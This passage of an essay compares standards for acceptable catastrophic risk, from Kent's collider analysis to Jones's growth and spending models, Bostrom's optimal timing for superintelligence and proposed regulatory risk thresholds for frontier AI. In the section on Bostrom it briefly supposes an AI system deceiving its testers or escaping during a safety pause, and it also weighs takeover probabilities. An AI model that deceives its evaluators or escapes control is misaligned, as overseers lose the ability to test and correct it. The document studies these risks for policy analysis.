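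Kent also compared the collider with British rules for disposing of nuclear waste. These capped the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people at one in 100,000, and required operators to keep looking for improvements until the risk was below one in a million. Kent assumed a typical accident would kill about five people, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident means 0.000005 expected deaths a year. A disaster that killed all six billion people would have the same expected deaths at a yearly probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which he rounded to 10⁻¹⁵.

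Counting future generations makes the limit stricter still. If ten billion people live at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, 10¹⁷ people are yet to live. That is ten million times today's population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent calls this calculation crude and concedes that it is hard to say who is harmed when people never come to exist.

The most serious difficulty with such limits is that they leave out benefits. Kent partly accepts this, granting that the collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives and that the probability of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But he insists that benefits can only show that a risk is worth taking, never that it is negligible, and the public had heard that the collider's risk was negligible.

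Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a standard under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. This limit is a million times looser than the one from the radiation rules. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes. The asteroid risk is also not unavoidable, since engineers are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

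It is also hard to prove that an experiment meets Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. By their formula for flawed arguments, a single safety argument with that chance of error can meet the limit only if the risk is below one in a trillion even when the argument is wrong. Kent's limit is more useful for showing how inconsistent public policy can be than as a test that an experiment could pass.

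His practical advice does not depend on the exact limit. He wants society to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to involve experts who have no stake in it. Otherwise, the scientists a laboratory happens to consult apply their own standard, and may choose it after seeing the result.

### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. He imagines a society with an AI system that raises consumption by 10% a year, compared with the 2% a year typical of American growth over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a fixed probability of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the system and, if it survives, keeps the standard of living it has reached.

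Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly probability of extinction, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Running the system for longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. With 10% growth, society should start only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Population size and the discount rate both cancel out.

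How long to continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a curvature parameter, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit no matter how much people consume, and v rises much faster. The table shows Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%.

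| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the best choice is not to run the system at all, for every value of γ in the table. Reporting that Jones considers a 33% risk acceptable would therefore be misleading. The same society that accepts a 33% risk over 40 years refuses a 2% risk for a single year, because one year of growth isn't worth that risk. Jones also says that his two yearly risks are "completely made up".

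The same assumptions also limit the risk worth taking in a single gamble. In the model's units, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6. If γ is 2, a year can never be worth more than 7, so no risk above one in seven, or 14%, is worth taking, however rich the survivors become. If γ is 3, the maximum value is 6.5 and the limit is one in 13, or about 8%. Both limits would be lower if living standards were going to rise without AI, since AI would then add less.

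People with different incomes should also accept different levels of risk. If γ is 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, so they should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. For someone who consumes twice the average, v is 13 and the limit is under 0.8%. A government that used the average would set the limit too low for the first person and too high for the second.

Jones's simple model has no option to wait while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth without AI and the possibility that a pause reduces the risk. In August 2025 he announced that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a pause is the best choice. Correcting the code changed the advice but not the estimated risk.

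### How much to spend on a smaller risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a later paper by Jones (2025), considers the cost of making AI safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if benefits to future generations are ignored. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion, and spending over 20% is justified in some cases.

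Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison shows that a country will accept such a loss in an emergency, but not that the amount was right. People could see that staying at home reduced infections, whereas nobody knows how much a billion dollars of AI research would improve safety.

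The full $100,000 is worth paying only for measures that remove the entire 1% risk, and measures that remove a fifth of it are worth $20,000. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, Klement's summary of Jones's results, puts the best level of spending at 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is half that in the main case. If the risk is unchanged but the measures remove 20% of it instead of half, the figure is 5.9%. Counting future generations gives 29.5%.

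These budgets are so far above present spending that the choice of probability hardly affects the direction of policy. Jones says in an article carried by Quality Digest that even at a 1% risk, people are willing to take "actions that are economically large and meaningful". In his growth model, by contrast, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% can cut the time AI is used from 40 years to zero.

### Bostrom's best date for superintelligence

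In Jones's growth model, however, even cautious people might accept a large risk if AI greatly reduced deaths from disease. Extra consumption soon adds little to well-being, but extra years of life are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

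Bostrom counts only the remaining years of people alive today. He gives them 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds and they then face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, they can expect about 1,400. A person who wants the longest expected life should therefore prefer an immediate launch to none at all if the risk of extinction, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

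which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

But developers can also wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p the risk of extinction if the launch is today, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that waiting pays only if

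p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the limit is 18.6%. If it removes half, the limit is 3.4%, and if it removes 90%, about 1%. During a year's delay, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. With 10% progress, the delay lowers a 50% risk by five percentage points, which outweighs that chance, but it lowers a 10% risk by only one point, which does not.

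The best delay before launching superintelligence is longest when safety improves moderately slowly. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little. In the main table of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an initial risk of 50% justifies a delay of 9.4 years if safety improves by 10% a year, 1.7 years if it improves by 90%, and no delay if it improves by 1%. If safety doesn't improve, the best choice is to launch immediately, even when the initial risk is 95%.

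Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary, assuming that research will speed up once researchers can study a finished system, then slow down as they use up the easier ideas. In one scenario, safety improves at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%, because the fast progress ends at that point.

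He summarises the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning hurrying towards the ability to build superintelligence and pausing just before its full use. In a scenario where that ability would normally arrive in ten years, it is best to reach it immediately if possible and then pause for 1.3 years, even at an initial risk of 50%. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress. If the finished system deceives its testers or escapes during the pause, that period could be the most dangerous as well as the most productive for research.

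In another version, developers don't know the risk and learn about it from tests, so a rule that responds to the results is better than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The assumed tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even a test this crude can be useful if a bad result stops the launch.

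### Who and what Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom finds that the best delay in launching AI is shorter for people who are old or ill, because they may not survive the wait. A healthy young person can wait longer for a safer system. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay further, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

Bostrom openly leaves out future generations, which is the largest omission. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, shows one way to include them, by weighing the danger of AI against other threats to humanity. In this model, the best time to launch AGI is when another year of safety work would raise humanity's chance of survival by no more than the other threats would lower it that year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and found that selfish actors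 should accept even larger risks.

Bostrom's dates change a lot if only humanity's survival matters. With a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes and safety progress of 10% a year, an initial AI risk of 10% would then justify waiting 22 years, until it has fallen to about 0.9%. On Bostrom's count, the same 10% justifies no delay. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.4 billion people would die during those 22 years. The choice between the two answers depends on how a person weighs these deaths against the existence of future generations, and better forecasts can't settle that.

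People alive today may also care about more than their own lifespan. On LessWrong, a critic of the paper pointed out that they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. He expected people to quote the paper in support of speeding up AI, although he said it gets its results by "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he would not defend the paper's standpoint as the correct one, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

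In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fairly describes the advice to hurry towards the capability, but it leaves out the pause that follows. Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

But he is sceptical of many kinds of pause. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and a ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. If computer hardware keeps improving during a pause, progress afterwards may be more abrupt and more dangerous. Strict enforcement could lead to excessive government control, and a temporary pause might become permanent. He prefers that a leading developer pause and use some of its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches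 up. This option disappears if rivals steal the lead, as Christiano fears.

### Four probabilities in the same models

The table applies each standard to a single launch with a 1%, 4%, 10% or 50% chance of killing everyone. The rows on consumption use Jones's assumptions about well-being and compare the gamble with staying at today's standard of living. The last row uses the 0.1% yearly risk from other causes.

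| Standard | 1% | 4% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Kent's limit from radiation rules | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Jones: rise in consumption needed if γ is 1 | 6% | 28% | 95% | About 400-fold |
| The same if γ is 2 | 6% | 33% | 200% | No rise is enough |
| The same if γ is 3 | 7% | 41% | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |
| Jones: value per person of removing a fifth of the risk | $20,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
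| Bostrom: now or never, 1,400 years of life if it succeeds | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| The same with 60 years of life | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| Bostrom: best delay if safety improves 10% a year | None | None | None | 9.4 years |
| The same if safety improves 50% a year | None | 3 months | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10% a year, with 60 years of life if it succeeds | None | None | 4.2 years | 20 years |
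| 10% a year, if only humanity's survival counts | 7 months | 14 years | 22 years | 38 years |

Raising the estimate from 4% to 10% reverses the answer in only two rows. A person whose γ is 3 would accept a 4% risk for a 41% rise in consumption, but no rise would make up for a 10% risk. Someone who expects superintelligence to add 20 years to life should launch immediately at 4% and wait about four years at 10%. In several other rows the revision changes the size of the response, as when the value of removing a fifth of the risk rises from $80,000 to $200,000 per person. The million-dollar figure for a 50% risk is a rough extension of the rule, since few people could pay that much.

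The answers vary far more within the 10% column than within most of the rows. At the same 10% probability, they range from stopping altogether, through a delay of 22 years, to launching at once. The disagreements are about whether future people count, how long people would live after a success, how much they value becoming richer, and whether a delay makes AI safer.

The rate at which safety improves is the easiest of these to investigate. At a 10% risk, the best delay in Bostrom's model is zero if safety improves by 10% a year and 1.6 years if it improves by 50%. Researchers can measure whether models of the same ability become easier to control over time, which would help in choosing a delay even if the overall risk remained a matter of opinion.

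Bostrom's risk is the probability of extinction, so readers also have to convert Christiano's 10% for an AI takeover before using it. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the 10% becomes 2.5%, and the best delay with safety progress of 50% a year falls from 1.6 years to none. However, this conversion treats a takeover that people survive as harmless, which Christiano would reject.

### Official probability limits for AI

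In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe more principled than a capability threshold, because it concerns the harm that people want to avoid. But it is harder to apply, because estimates of the risk are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use it to work out capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the limits.

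Kent's account of the collider supports setting a limit on the acceptable probability of harm in advance. Brookhaven's advisers called their margin comfortable without comparing it with any existing standard. OpenAI similarly named no acceptable probability of harm when it released GPT-6 Astra. An agreed limit would prevent a company from choosing its standard after seeing its test results. People could also compare that limit with the one for nuclear waste to see whether society demands less safety from AI.

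But an official risk limit could create false confidence. The forecasters' estimates of nuclear risk in London differed by a factor of about a million, and a company free to choose its own experts could meet almost any limit. Bostrom accepts that allowing launches that meet safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but he doubts that regulators could specify sensible criteria precisely enough. The limit would also have to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each released four models a year, and each model carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 4% a year.

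The compromise by Koessler and her co-authors avoids part of this problem. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major epidemic, and specialists estimate that a certain ability to help novices would add 0.5 points without safeguards. A company whose model has that ability must then show that its safeguards remove 98% of the added risk. If the estimate is five times too high, removing 90% is enough.

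Testers can measure how often safeguards stop someone who keeps trying to misuse a model, which is easier than measuring a yearly risk of 0.01%.
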